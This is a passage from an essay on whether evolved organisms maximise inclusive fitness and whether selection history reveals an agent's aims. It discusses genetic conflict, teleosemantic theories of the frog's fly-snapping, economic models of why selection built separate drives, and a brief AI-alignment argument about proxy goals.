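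The result does not cover traits that affect migration, and the goal is not unique, since other functions would lead to the same behaviour. It is also easy to misunderstand what the animal is "choosing". In one of Lehmann and colleagues' examples, two animals help each other repeatedly, and each gives a fixed amount plus some multiple of what its partner gave last time. Selection acts on the multiple, so the animals behave as if each had chosen the best multiple once, at birth, rather than working out the best amount to give in each round. With an unusual partner, an animal following this rule could do much worse than one that could choose freely.

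### Folk inclusive fitness

The biologists Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions think the problem lies in Hamilton's measure and have proposed that organisms act as if they maximised a different quantity, folk inclusive fitness. Unlike Hamilton's measure, it counts all of an individual's own offspring, including those it had thanks to others, and adds the individual's effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness.

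Fromhage and colleagues argue that inclusive fitness can't explain termite queens, who can't reproduce without workers. If all the queen's offspring count towards the workers' inclusive fitness, being a queen seems to be worth nothing. Wild and West reply, as they do for the species that breeds in pairs, that a queen who swapped roles with a related worker would lose more than she gained. This answers the objection about queens, but it doesn't explain why the worker keeps working, since she would gain as much from the swap as the queen would lose.

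Wild and West then set two conditions for a maximand: the individual must be able to control it, and selection must favour genes that increase it. They say that folk inclusive fitness fails both. An animal with unusually helpful siblings has high folk inclusive fitness without having done anything to increase it. And because the measure double counts help, an allele can raise it and still become rarer, like the allele in the previous section that gives its carrier one fewer offspring and her full siblings 1.5 more.

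Fromhage and Jennions recognise the double counting and propose to correct it by comparing an individual's folk inclusive fitness with what it would have been if that individual alone had acted differently. The help the individual receives is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. In Wild and West's example of offspring leaving a crowded birthplace, the remaining difference is the effect on inclusive fitness. Wild and West conclude that the new measure introduces an error and then removes it.

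Their criticism is convincing if biologists use folk inclusive fitness to compare individuals, since an individual's total may mostly reflect its family's behaviour. It matters less for the idea of an organism as a maximising agent, because an agent choosing between options can ignore anything that is the same for all of them. In cases like the crowded birthplace, the two measures would lead it to the same choice. But Wild and West note that nobody has shown that the correction always leads back to inclusive fitness, so the measures may not agree in every case.

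The condition about control must also be read generously for inclusive fitness to meet it. Inclusive fitness still includes the average effects of other individuals, which no single animal controls. Wild and West treat these effects as a fixed background because everyone is affected equally.

### Unity of purpose

All of these proposals assume that an organism has one maximand. Okasha calls the underlying condition "unity of purpose". Wilson explains in his review that this means an organism's different traits evolved because they contributed to a single goal, the organism's fitness. Okasha thinks we shouldn't treat an organism as an agent if its traits evolved for conflicting reasons.

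Most genes in an organism tend to spread by the same means, because they all depend on its survival and reproduction. But some spread at its expense. Okasha's example is a mitochondrial gene that stops a flowering plant from making pollen. Plants usually pass on their mitochondria through seeds, not pollen. Suppose a normal plant produces ten seeds and fathers ten more through its pollen, while a plant with the gene uses the saved resources to produce twelve seeds. The mitochondrial gene gets into twelve seeds instead of ten, so it spreads. But the plant is a parent of twelve seeds instead of twenty, so most of its other genes do worse, and giving up pollen makes no sense as a strategy for the plant.

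Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, describe several other kinds of genetic conflict. Transposable elements copy themselves into new places in the genome. Segregation distorters get into more than half of an organism's sperm or eggs. If a male had 100 offspring, an ordinary allele that he inherited from one parent would reach about 50 of them. A distorter that got into 90 per cent of his sperm but cut his offspring to 80 would reach 72, so it could spread even though it made him less fertile.

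Conflict can arise even over what an individual's inclusive fitness is. In some genes, known as imprinted genes, the copy from one parent is more active than the copy from the other. David Haig explained this by noting that the two copies can have different relatedness to the same relative. Suppose that a fetus can take extra food from its mother, which would raise its own expected number of offspring by 0.1 and lower that of a later half-sibling, with a different father, by 0.3. The usual relatedness between half-siblings is one quarter, which gives

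0.1 − (0.25 × 0.3) = +0.025

so the fetus should take the food. But one quarter is an average. An allele that the fetus got from its mother has a relatedness of one half to the half-sibling, and an allele from its father has a relatedness of zero. The result is −0.05 for the mother's allele and +0.1 for the father's. Selection can therefore favour an allele that promotes growth when it comes from the father and is less active when it comes from the mother. Ågren and Patten report that the evidence largely fits Haig's theory. In such cases, the fetus's behaviour may reflect a contest between its genes and not the maximising of any single quantity.

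Biologists often respond by treating genes as the agents. This is also as-if language, and some population geneticists dislike it. Brian Charlesworth, in a review of a book on genetic conflict, objected that genes don't "want" anything. Ågren and Patten recommend using such language to come up with hypotheses and then checking them with explicit models of gene frequencies.

Wilson thinks Okasha's condition is too strict. People have conflicting motives, yet we treat them as agents unless the conflict is extreme, and Wilson suggests that biological unity also comes in degrees. This seems right. A plant that makes no pollen because of a mitochondrial gene still has roots, leaves and defences that work together, and it would be unhelpful to stop describing its thorns as protection. Levin and Grafen add that the rest of the genome tends to suppress genes that spread at its expense. Genetic conflict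 is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that organisms maximise inclusive fitness exactly than against the claim that they do so approximately. It matters most for traits that the conflicting genes affect directly, such as pollen production and growth in the womb.

### The case for an approximation

Levin and Grafen accept that inclusive fitness is hard to define when fitness effects aren't additive. They also accept that mean offspring number, which includes the effects of help that individuals receive, predicts gene frequencies in a wider range of mathematical models. They defend inclusive fitness because it is more useful for studying real animals.

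Their main practical argument is that biologists can use inclusive fitness without identifying the gene involved. Suppose an allele makes birds feed a starving sibling, and such emergencies are rare. The helpers lose some offspring, and the siblings they save gain more. A biologist who compared helpers with all the other birds would find that helpers leave fewer offspring, even if the allele is spreading, because many of the saved birds carry the allele but have never had an opportunity to help, and she would count them as non-helpers. Offspring numbers would give the right answer only if she knew which birds carried the allele. With inclusive fitness, she can instead estimate how many offspring the helpers lose, how many the recipients gain, and how closely the two are related.

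Inclusive fitness also helps researchers choose what to study. If animals trade off a relative's offspring against their own at a rate set by relatedness, then species with unusual family structures, or animals that seem to ignore that rate, are good places to test the theory. Critics who would rather build a separate genetic model for each species give up this general guidance.

Levin and Grafen go further and claim that without inclusive fitness there would be no useful theoretical approach to social behaviour. This claim is hard to assess, partly because it depends on what happens when the approximation fails. They suspect that the errors depend on genetic details and push different traits in different directions, in which case no better general principle is available. But they admit that they are guessing, because the relevant research is lacking. They advise biologists to be cautious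 if the environment has changed recently, or if relatives tend to do the same unusual thing on the same occasion and the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects.

A correct prediction, such as how much food a cub will leave for its sibling, supports the explanation of that behaviour and makes the assumption of maximisation more credible. But Levin and Grafen say that researchers can't usually test whether animals actually maximise inclusive fitness, because that would require the genetic information that the approach lets them do without.

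## Can an agent's selection history tell us what it aims at?

An animal could behave exactly as if it were maximising inclusive fitness and still be aiming at something else. People often assume otherwise, arguing that if selection for X shaped an agent, the agent must aim at X. By this reasoning, we must want descendants deep down because our ancestors left many.

Here, an agent aims at X if it represents X as a goal and uses that goal to choose what to do. Inferring this aim from the agent's selection history requires a clear account of what was selected for and a reason to think that selection for a result produces agents that represent that result, and both are harder to provide than they seem.

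### A toy that sorts balls

In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober used his young son's toy to explain what "selection for" means, in a passage that *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) reproduces. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of plastic discs, with large holes in the top disc and smaller ones further down. Shaking it sorts the balls by size, and the smallest end up at the bottom.

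Suppose all the smallest balls are green. Only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. A small red ball would also get through, and a large green one would get stuck. The toy therefore produces selection of green balls, but selection for small size.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines the biological versions in the same way. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait if organisms that have it are fitter on average, whatever the reason. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, so both traits spread when hearts did, but only the pumping helped organisms survive and reproduce.

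The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini rejected this distinction in their 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. They argued that natural selection has no mind, so it can't tell apart two traits that always occur together. Sober (2010) replies in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* that the distinction is the one between cause and correlation. A biologist could muffle a heart without stopping it from pumping, or stop the pumping and keep the noise, and see which change harmed the animal. If two genes always occur together, she can disable each in turn. She needs a mind to run the experiment, but the causal fact she discovers doesn't depend on anyone's mind. Sober's argument is stronger. Fodor had already accepted that a version of the toy with round red marbles, which is also mindless, sorts for shape and not for colour.

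We can often say what there was selection for, but the answer usually has several parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of an antelope gene that changes the shape of haemoglobin. The change increases the animal's oxygen uptake, which lets it move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. Better food makes it healthier and better at escaping predators, so it has more offspring. Every step helped cause the gene's success, so there was selection for all of them.

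### The frog that snaps at flies

A frog snaps at anything small and dark that moves past its eyes. In a pond, most such things are flies or other food, but in a laboratory the frog may snap at a pellet. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the frog was trying to catch.

Philosophers have argued about this frog for decades because some of them hope to use natural selection to explain what mental states are about. On their theories, what a signal in the frog's brain represents depends on what the relevant parts of the brain were selected to do. This is a careful version of the inference from selection history to aims, and the frog is simple enough to make the problems with it easy to see.

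In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor allows that a frog's catching flies is plausibly an adaptation, but he objects that this doesn't tell us how to describe what the frog detects. If flies and small, dark, moving things always went together in the frog's habitat, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The selection history therefore fits whether we say the frog's signal means "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing".

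The usual reply, Sober's distinction between selection for and selection of, doesn't help much here. A heart's thumping is a side effect of its pumping, but frogs got fed by responding to small, dark, moving things, so the prey's appearance and its food value both contributed to the mechanism's success. Goode and Griffiths (1995), in *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction*, criticised philosophers for using the distinction to choose between descriptions of this kind.

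Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander each try to pick out one part of the causal history. Millikan looks at the system that uses the signal to catch prey. In the past, a snap helped that system spread only when there was food where the frog snapped. She concludes that the signal means "frog food", so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

Neander looks instead at the visual system, which produces the signal. Selection can favour a response only if some animals can make it, and a frog's eyes and brain cannot detect nutrients. On her account, the signal means something like "small, dark and moving", so the frog is right about the pellet. Her account does count it as a mistake when a frog with certain kinds of brain damage tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

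Millikan's account seems to make the meaning of a frog's signal too detailed. An infected fly doesn't help a frog, nor does a healthy fly if a crow is nearby. If the signal means whatever had to be true for snapping to help the frog, it seems to mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Neander avoids this problem by limiting the signal's meaning to what the frog can detect, which excludes infections, and her answer also fits the way vision scientists work. But her answer is about perception, and a theory of how a hungry person sees a round red object doesn't tell us that she wants something to eat.

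Daniel Dennett thinks the indeterminacy is harmless. *Agential thinking* (Veit 2021) reports that he considers it useful to describe evolved things as agents, a habit Peter Godfrey-Smith calls "Darwinian paranoia". The indeterminacy does seem harmless for the frog. Once we know what makes the frog snap and that snapping usually feeds it, we can predict its behaviour in the pond, and it isn't clear what a further fact about its "real" target would add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can't be so relaxed about indeterminacy in human mental states. Someone who wants food and someone who wants sweetness will choose differently when they read the label on a diet drink.

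### Creatures that like red

The gap between selection and aims is wider in Pietroski's imaginary species, the kimu. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, the kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy it, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. The mutation spreads only because the climbers avoid being eaten by snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn.

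Kimu were selected for getting away from snorf, and seeing red never benefited them in itself. Yet Pietroski thinks it is obvious that kimu want to see red. A kimu may never have met a snorf and might not recognise one. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, a kimu would walk eagerly towards the flag.

Millikan accepts that on her theory the brain state means something like "fewer snorf this way". Price defends this reading on the grounds that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than looking at flowers. It may be a better reason, but it doesn't seem to be the kimu's reason, and the reading gives the wrong prediction about the flag. On Neander's theory, the state represents red.

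David Papineau applies the idea directly to desires. In his view, a desire's object is the effect that led selection to favour the desire, or to favour the ability to form desires of that type. One objection is that people may want sex and not babies, even if selection favoured the desire for sex because it led to babies. Another is that people want things no ancestor wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wishes to dance around a magnolia tree with carrots for horns. Papineau can answer that new desires are built from older concepts, each with its own history. But then the history explains the concepts, and we have to look at the person to learn what desire she has built from them.

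### Fitness over what period?

Anyone who tries to avoid choosing between the steps by saying that organisms aim at the last one, fitness, still has to specify fitness over what period.

In a hypothetical population of annual plants, good and bad years are equally common and affect every plant alike. A risky type leaves three offspring in a good year and one in a bad year, an average of two. A steady type always leaves 1.9. The risky type is fitter when judged by the average for a single year.

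But numbers of descendants multiply from year to year. Over one good and one bad year, a risky plant's line grows by a factor of 3 × 1 = 3, and a steady plant's line by 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.61. The relevant average is the geometric mean, which for the risky type is the square root of 3, or about 1.73 a year. After ten good years and ten bad ones, a risky plant has 59,049 descendants and a steady plant about 376,000.

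Even over longer periods, the ordinary average is a poor guide to which type will usually have more descendants. After 20 years, the expected number of descendants is still higher for the risky type, at about 1.05 million, because a few very lucky runs of good years produce enormous numbers. But the steady type is ahead about 75 per cent of the time after 20 years, and about 96 per cent of the time after 100 years.

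The result also depends on the plants having their good and bad years at the same time. If each plant had its own good or bad year, depending on where its seed fell, a large population of the risky type would roughly double every year and outgrow the steady type. *The natures of selection*, which discusses selection against variation in offspring number, concludes that there is no principled way to decide which features of a population count as contributing to fitness.

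A biologist can use whichever measure of fitness predicts what will spread in the population she is studying. Having several measures is more of a problem for someone who says that organisms aim at fitness, since each would be a different aim. An agent that wanted as many offspring as possible next year would choose a risky strategy, and an agent that wanted its line to last would choose a steady one. If all the plants in a meadow are of the steady type, that shows that steady plants did better, not that they aim to make their lines last.

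### Was fitness ever the target?

One can also argue that selection never had fitness as its target. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 36 pale, 48 intermediate and 16 dark ones, and that colour depends on a single gene. She breeds from all the pale moths, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The allele for paleness rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent, and each copy of it leaves about 1.4 times as many copies as each copy of the dark allele. That ratio compares the alleles' fitness, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. She was selecting for paleness, and the difference in fitness measures how strongly she selected for it.

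The same arithmetic applies if birds that eat conspicuous moths do the selecting instead of a breeder. When soot blackened English cities, dark moths were harder to see and became more common. When the air cleared, the same happened to pale moths. On this view, selection had one target and then the opposite one, and "fitness" was our name for whatever was succeeding at the time. Sober's favourite example, Fisher's model of the sex ratio, is similar, since a surplus of males produces selection for having daughters.

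If this is right, we should expect people to care about the particular things they were selected to care about, such as food, sex and the safety of their children, and mostly they do. They were never selected to aim at fitness itself, so we shouldn't expect them to aim at it.

The best reply is that these targets weren't arbitrary. The breeder picks a colour first, and her choice makes pale moths fit. In the wild, the soot and the birds come first, and dark moths spread because their colour helps them survive and reproduce. The favoured colour changes but is always favoured for this reason, just as the tactics that win a game of Go depend on the opponent while the rules for winning stay the same.

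This reply is correct about what unites the different episodes of selection, and Sober's definition of "selection for" already mentions reproductive success. But that is why fitness can't itself be one of the traits selected for. Selection for fitness would mean that leaving more offspring causes organisms to leave more offspring. Fodor compared being selected for to getting rich, which people do in too many ways for there to be a theory of it. Sober agrees that little of substance can be said about what all cases of selection for a trait have in common, although he thinks biologists have good theories of particular kinds. Reproductive success explains why some traits spread and others disappeared. Whether those traits ever included a desire for reproductive success is a separate question about our ancestors' minds.

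If we replace fitness with a specific selected trait, such as "wanting children", we can safely infer the aim from the trait, but only because the trait's description already includes the aim. Usually we know only that our ancestors had children and kept enough of them alive. Wanting children could have produced that result, and so could enjoying sex and feeling tender towards babies. We can't tell which of these drives were responsible just from the fact that the children survived.

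### Watching what the agent does

An obvious alternative is to ignore history and watch the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this also has a limit. They write about inverse reinforcement learning, the use of a computer program to infer what people want from how they behave.

They describe an agent with three things. Its policy, π, says what it does in every situation. Its reward function, R, says how much it values each action in each situation. Its planner, p, is whatever turns the values into behaviour, including all the agent's biases and blunders. So

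p(R) = π

An observer sees only the agent's policy, π. For any reward function, some planner would produce that policy, if only a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

The frog that snaps at pellets might want food and be poor at recognising it. It might want to snap at small, dark, moving things, and do so perfectly. It might hate snapping and always choose the option it likes least. More observation won't decide between these explanations, because the ambiguity remains even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

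Scientists usually deal with surplus hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They find that the silly explanations are among the simplest, because anyone who has the policy can construct them in a few steps. Reversing both the goals and the planner, so that the agent wants the opposite and consistently fails to get it, adds almost nothing to the length. They also argue, though they can't prove it, that a sensible account of a human being is much longer. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

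One way to infer people's aims from their selection history is to assume that their behaviour was close to rational in ancestral environments and count the rest as error. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a similar proposal and object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is "certainly not the case". Even if we are less certain of that, the proposal can't be evidence that selection history reveals people's aims, because it assumes this as a premise.

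The result still leaves room to infer what an agent aims at. It allows planners of any kind, including absurd ones, yet people agree fairly often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals and mistakes are plausible. Their result also concerns only behaviour. An anatomist who finds that a frog's visual system can't respond to nutrients has learned something that isn't in any record of the frog's snaps.

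### Pulling the candidates apart

Selection history can still narrow down what an agent aims at. If a drive spread through selection, acting on it must have been associated with reproductive success in the conditions where it spread. The candidate targets of the frog's snap include insects, food, offspring, and small, dark, moving things. A drive to catch things that regularly poisoned frogs is not a serious candidate. The kimu example shows that the list must include things that were merely associated with success, like the colour red, as well as those that caused it. The list won't include everything an agent wants, since people also learn to want things, such as cigarettes, that didn't help their ancestors reproduce.

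Experiments can then separate candidate aims that coincided in the past. An experimenter could offer a frog moving pellets that contain no food, and food that doesn't move. If the frog snapped at the pellets and ignored the food, we would know which features trigger the snap, but someone who thinks the frog is after food could still call both responses mistakes. To test this, the experimenter could use pellets that the frog can tell apart from flies, and let it swallow plenty of them. If it stopped snapping at the pellets but kept snapping at flies, something the pellets lacked would matter to it. If it never stopped snapping at the pellets, that would count against food as its aim, though not decisively, because the frog might be unable to learn that the pellets aren't food.

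This kind of test assumes that an agent that has learned that two things differ, and can act on the difference, will usually choose the one it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann say we need an assumption of this sort. If the agent is a person, the experimenter can simply explain the difference. Someone who knows that a diet drink contains no sugar and likes it just as much as a sugary one is at least partly after the taste.

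A test can distinguish between two possible aims only if they would lead to different behaviour in that test. Giving a frog pellets that look like food can show whether it aims at food or at things that look like food, but not whether it aims at food or at offspring. To test that, we would need a frog that understood that eating a meal would leave it with fewer descendants. When an animal's surroundings change, a cue that used to be reliable sometimes leads it to a choice that lowers its fitness, but the animal presumably doesn't know this. People can know when a choice will leave them with fewer descendants, and can also know how to have more than they do, so their choices are better evidence about whether they want descendants.

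## Why would selection build separate drives rather than a desire for fitness?

People and other animals have hunger, lust, fear, tenderness towards the young and many other proxy drives, which are motivations directed at things that correlated with fitness in ancestral conditions. An animal that instead wanted descendants, and treated food, mates and shelter only as ways of getting them, would seem to have an advantage over one that liked sweet fruit and sex for their own sake, because it could stop eating fruit once fruit stopped helping.

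### Adaptation-executors

*The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) describes organisms as adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximisers. Past selection left each organism with mechanisms that interact with its surroundings to cause its behaviour, whether or not that behaviour raises its fitness today.

Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman, Susan, who salts her eggs. Someone who sees people as fitness-maximisers would ask how the salt raises her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how it matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, the long period before farming. Their question would still have a good answer if Susan had dangerously high blood pressure that made salt harmful to her.

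They accept that some mechanisms pursue goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. But they are sure that none of these mechanisms represents fitness as a goal, and they think that probably no computational system could. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) compares a mind running on the rule "maximise your offspring" to a chess program consisting only of the rule "win".

A chess program with only the goal of winning couldn't choose a first move. Real chess programs combine that goal with ways of searching through moves and judging positions. The comparison shows that a desire for fitness would be useless by itself, but it leaves open whether selection could have added one to the rest of the mind.

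Symons is more convincing about evidence. He criticises human behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour varies with circumstances and often compare how many children people have. Crook and Crook, for example, concluded that polyandry, in which a woman has several husbands, raised fitness for some Tibetans. Symons objects that many different psychologies could produce that result. The conditions Crook and Crook describe include landlords, monasteries and taxes, which are too recent to have shaped a special mechanism.

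Counting children can also hide an adaptation. Even if fever fights infection, people with the highest fevers may have fewer children because they were the sickest.

Symons also describes smoking among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. In one day, some walked for nine hours and worked for two to get enough tobacco and cannabis for the next twelve hours. Symons sees no reason to expect a hidden fitness benefit, though a researcher who expects people to maximise fitness has to look for one. He thinks the drugs' effects on the brain could teach us about mechanisms that evolved for other purposes.

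### The behavioural ecologists' case

Behavioural ecologists start from how flexible humans are. People live in bands, kingdoms and suburbs, with many kinds of marriage, and it seems unlikely that each arrangement has its own evolved mechanism. Robin Dunbar suggested that a single rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible, produces different behaviour in different circumstances. Austin Hughes thought it methodologically weak to explain present behaviour by past advantages, and wanted biological explanations to rest on what behaviour contributes to inclusive fitness now. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) quote both in *The Past Explains the Present*.

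According to Symons, Paul Turke went further and proposed consciousness as the mechanism. Turke argued that it evolved to deal with the new social situations that people with culture keep creating. It lets them imagine what might happen, using information from more specialised mechanisms. He thought comparisons of reproductive success would show how closely consciousness approximates a general fitness-maximiser. The idea is reasonable, since people who could deal only with recurring situations would have done badly among inventive neighbours. Most of Turke's colleagues denied that anyone consciously strives for fitness, and some thought people pursue it more effectively without knowing it.

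William Irons, another founder of the field, proposed in 1979 that people strive for whatever their society counts as success, and that this usually helps them to reproduce. His view does not require people to desire fitness, and Tooby and Cosmides cite a later work of his to support their own. A behavioural ecologist can therefore count children to test whether people act as if they were maximising fitness, without taking a position on what people want.

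Tooby and Cosmides reply that a match between behaviour and fitness itself needs explaining. Geographers could see that the coasts of Africa and the Americas matched, but they needed plate tectonics to understand why. On this view, behaviour that is adaptive today is adaptive because the present resembles the past in the relevant ways.

This seems right, but the term "adaptation-executor" doesn't specify what the adaptations are. One of them could have been a planner that wants descendants, which is close to Turke's proposal. So we need to know why selection would have favoured separate drives over such a planner.

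### One life is too small a sample

One reason is that animals have too few offspring to learn from. Suppose an animal wants offspring and can nest either early or late. One option gives 0.1 more offspring on average, and the number of offspring varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 1.5. The usual formula for the number of lives needed to detect the difference is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 0.1² ≈ 3,500 per option

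The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The animal has only one life. Even if it could live one life each way and then choose the more successful way, it would choose correctly only about 52 per cent of the time.

This limit doesn't apply to selection, because selection acts on the results of thousands of lives. If the average is two offspring, an extra 0.1 offspring is a 5 per cent advantage, enough to spread the sugar-liking allele in the earlier example.

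An animal that wants food can learn much faster. Suppose one feeding site yields 2,200 calories a day and another 2,000, with a standard deviation of 500. By the same formula, the animal needs about 100 days at each site to detect the difference, and a mistake means a few poor meals.

*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives an example with a much larger difference. Option A produces two offspring with probability two thirds and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability one third and one otherwise. An individual that tries each once and commits to the option that did better, tossing a coin if they tie, chooses B a third of the time. Such individuals average about 1.56 offspring after committing, compared with 1.67 for those born with a preference for A.

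These calculations apply to individuals that learn only from their own offspring. People don't need the experience of 3,500 lives to learn that starving people don't have children, because they can watch their neighbours or reason from what they know about pregnancy. The sampling problem is therefore a good explanation of why animals have drives, but a weaker one of why people don't also have a desire for descendants.

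### Inherited values and learned odds

Economists have modelled how selection and learning could play different roles in shaping behaviour. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) uses a "bandit problem", named after slot machines, in which an individual repeatedly chooses between options whose odds it doesn't know. A utility function represents how much the individual values each outcome.

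Suppose that catching a fish raises expected offspring three times as much as finding a basket of berries, and that selection has made an animal like a fish three times as much as a basket of berries. The animal catches a fish on 40 per cent of its trips to the stream and finds a basket of berries on 90 per cent of its trips to the wood. A trip to the stream is worth 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and a trip to the wood 0.9, so the animal should fish. If its success rate at the stream falls to 20 per cent, a trip there is worth only 0.6 and the animal should switch to berries. It can learn these percentages from experience without knowing why fish are worth more.

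Robson shows that tastes of this kind, combined with a simple rule of thumb that needs no beliefs about probabilities, lead to the best choice whatever the odds. He also proves the converse, that any rule that works for all odds must behave as if it contained exactly these values. An animal that liked fish only twice as much as berries would wrongly go to the wood (0.9 against 0.8) instead of the stream.

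So in this model, an animal can behave as if it were maximising expected offspring while wanting only fish and berries, because its separate drives for those foods produce that behaviour.

Robson and Robalino compare the arrangement to a firm whose owner sets the manager's incentives but leaves daily decisions to the manager, who knows more about local conditions. Inherited tastes reflect many generations' experience of which diets are healthy, while the individual animal knows where food is this week. If the whole problem stayed the same for long enough, selection could fix the best behaviour directly, and the animal would not need a utility function. If the value of each food changed as fast as its location, inherited tastes would be out of date. The arrangement works best when what is good for an animal changes slowly but the ways of getting it change quickly.

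### Correcting an agent's mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, consider an agent that cares about reproductive success. They show that if it fully understood the causes and probabilities involved, it would do best by wanting only descendants, because any extra liking for food or sex would sometimes lead it to a worse choice.

They then suppose that it reasons imperfectly. The agent can accept or refuse an option, such as a risky meal. Its chance of success, meaning that it survives long enough to reproduce, is p if it eats and q if it doesn't. It gets a noisy signal about each chance and has to turn both signals into estimates by the same rule, even if one is far less reliable. Success gives it one unit of utility, and eating gives it y units. If δ is how much it thinks eating improves its chances, it eats when

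y + δ > 0

If the agent correctly estimates everything food does for it, it doesn't need to enjoy eating, and the best value of y, its liking for food, is zero. Otherwise, the best y makes it indifferent between eating and not eating when the two are really equally good. The liking therefore corrects the agent's errors in close decisions and doesn't measure how valuable food is.

In one of their examples, q is always one third and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent sees p exactly, but its signal about q is pure noise, and it trusts both equally. If it wants only success, it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Adding the best liking for food, y = 1/3, raises this to about 52.5 per cent. An agent that knew q would succeed about 55.6 per cent of the time, so the crude liking for food recovers almost half of the success lost to the noisy signal.

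The less informative an agent's beliefs are, the stronger the drive should be. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't go long without blinking, since they would rarely have reliable evidence that not blinking was a good idea.

Selection could have improved beliefs instead, but Samuelson and Swinkels think tastes are much easier to adjust. If some people like carrots slightly more than others, those whose liking suits their needs will leave more children, even if nobody knows about vitamin A. A small mutation might strengthen sexual desire, but it is hard to see how a mutation could give people the knowledge that a random sexual encounter has about a 2 per cent chance of leading to a birth.

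The model also gives a reason for temptation. A hunter may know a lot about the dangers of today's hunt but little about whether there will be a famine next year. So it helps if her beliefs have more influence on whether she hunts than on whether she eats a steak already in front of her. Selection can achieve this by making it unpleasant to leave visible food uneaten. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why cashews are hard to resist on the table and easy to leave in the pantry. If so, conflict between a person's drives and her plans doesn't necessarily mean that her drives are out of date.

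But the agent in their model always wants reproductive success, and they show that it would do worse without that desire. The model therefore explains why selection would add other drives, but not why the desire for reproductive success would be missing.

### Relative rewards

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), Luis Rayo and Gary Becker treat happiness as a measuring instrument that helps an individual rank its options. The instrument has a limited range and can't register very small differences.

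Suppose an animal can distinguish ten levels of satisfaction. If these cover everything from 0 to 10,000 calories a day, each level spans 1,000 calories, and sites that yield 2,200 and 2,400 feel the same. If the levels cover only 1,500 to 2,500, each spans 100 calories, and the animal can tell which site is better. But once it finds a site that yields 4,000, the scale has to move up, or every site above 2,500 will feel equally good.

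Rayo and Becker conclude that selection favours happiness that depends on success relative to a benchmark, which changes with an individual's own experience and its peers' success. Robson and Robalino reach a similar conclusion from the noisiness of the brain and connect it with the "hedonic treadmill", the tendency for the pleasure of an improvement to fade. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that such adjustments could also explain why people routinely overestimate how much their choices will satisfy them.

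A reward that depends on expectations is useful for choosing between options but is a poor measure of fitness. A mother of six who expected six might be no happier than a mother of three who expected three, although she has twice as many children.

### Vicarious selectors

The psychologist Donald Campbell described drives and senses as "vicarious selectors", meaning that they stand in for natural selection. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of an animal that survives by spitting out a bitter berry. Without a sense of taste, it might swallow the berry and die of poisoning.

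Campbell thought these selectors form a hierarchy. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn. An animal that can picture walking into a thorn bush, and expects it to hurt, can stop before it is hurt. Intelligence adds foresight in this case, but the animal still judges the imagined future by the pain it expects.

Heylighen denies that the selectors combine into a single utility function. They work on different problems and over different periods, and the brain settles conflicts between them by something like a discussion. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, also doubts the economists' view and argues that Robson overlooks useful ideas from other evolutionary theorists.

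Robson's converse result limits this disagreement. If an animal chose well under all possible odds, its trade-offs would have to fit a single scale, however its brain produced them. Real animals have faced only some of those odds, so their trade-offs can be inconsistent in situations their ancestors rarely encountered.

Heylighen also calls an organism's values its internal representation of the demands of fitness. This is only loosely true, since an animal can reject a bitter berry without representing death or offspring. He adds that selection removes organisms that systematically make such mistakes. That takes many generations, and tobacco reached the Efe only recently.

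### Can a genome point to an idea?

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who work on AI alignment, give a different reason why selection didn't build a desire for fitness. Turner set out the argument in 2022 in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. Genes can connect a reward to sugar on the tongue because the taste receptors and their nerves develop in much the same way in everyone. But people learn abstract concepts after birth. No gene can specify in advance which neurons will encode "death" or "family" in a particular brain, so a gene can't simply attach a reward to those concepts. Inclusive fitness is an extreme case, because nobody had the concept until the 1960s.

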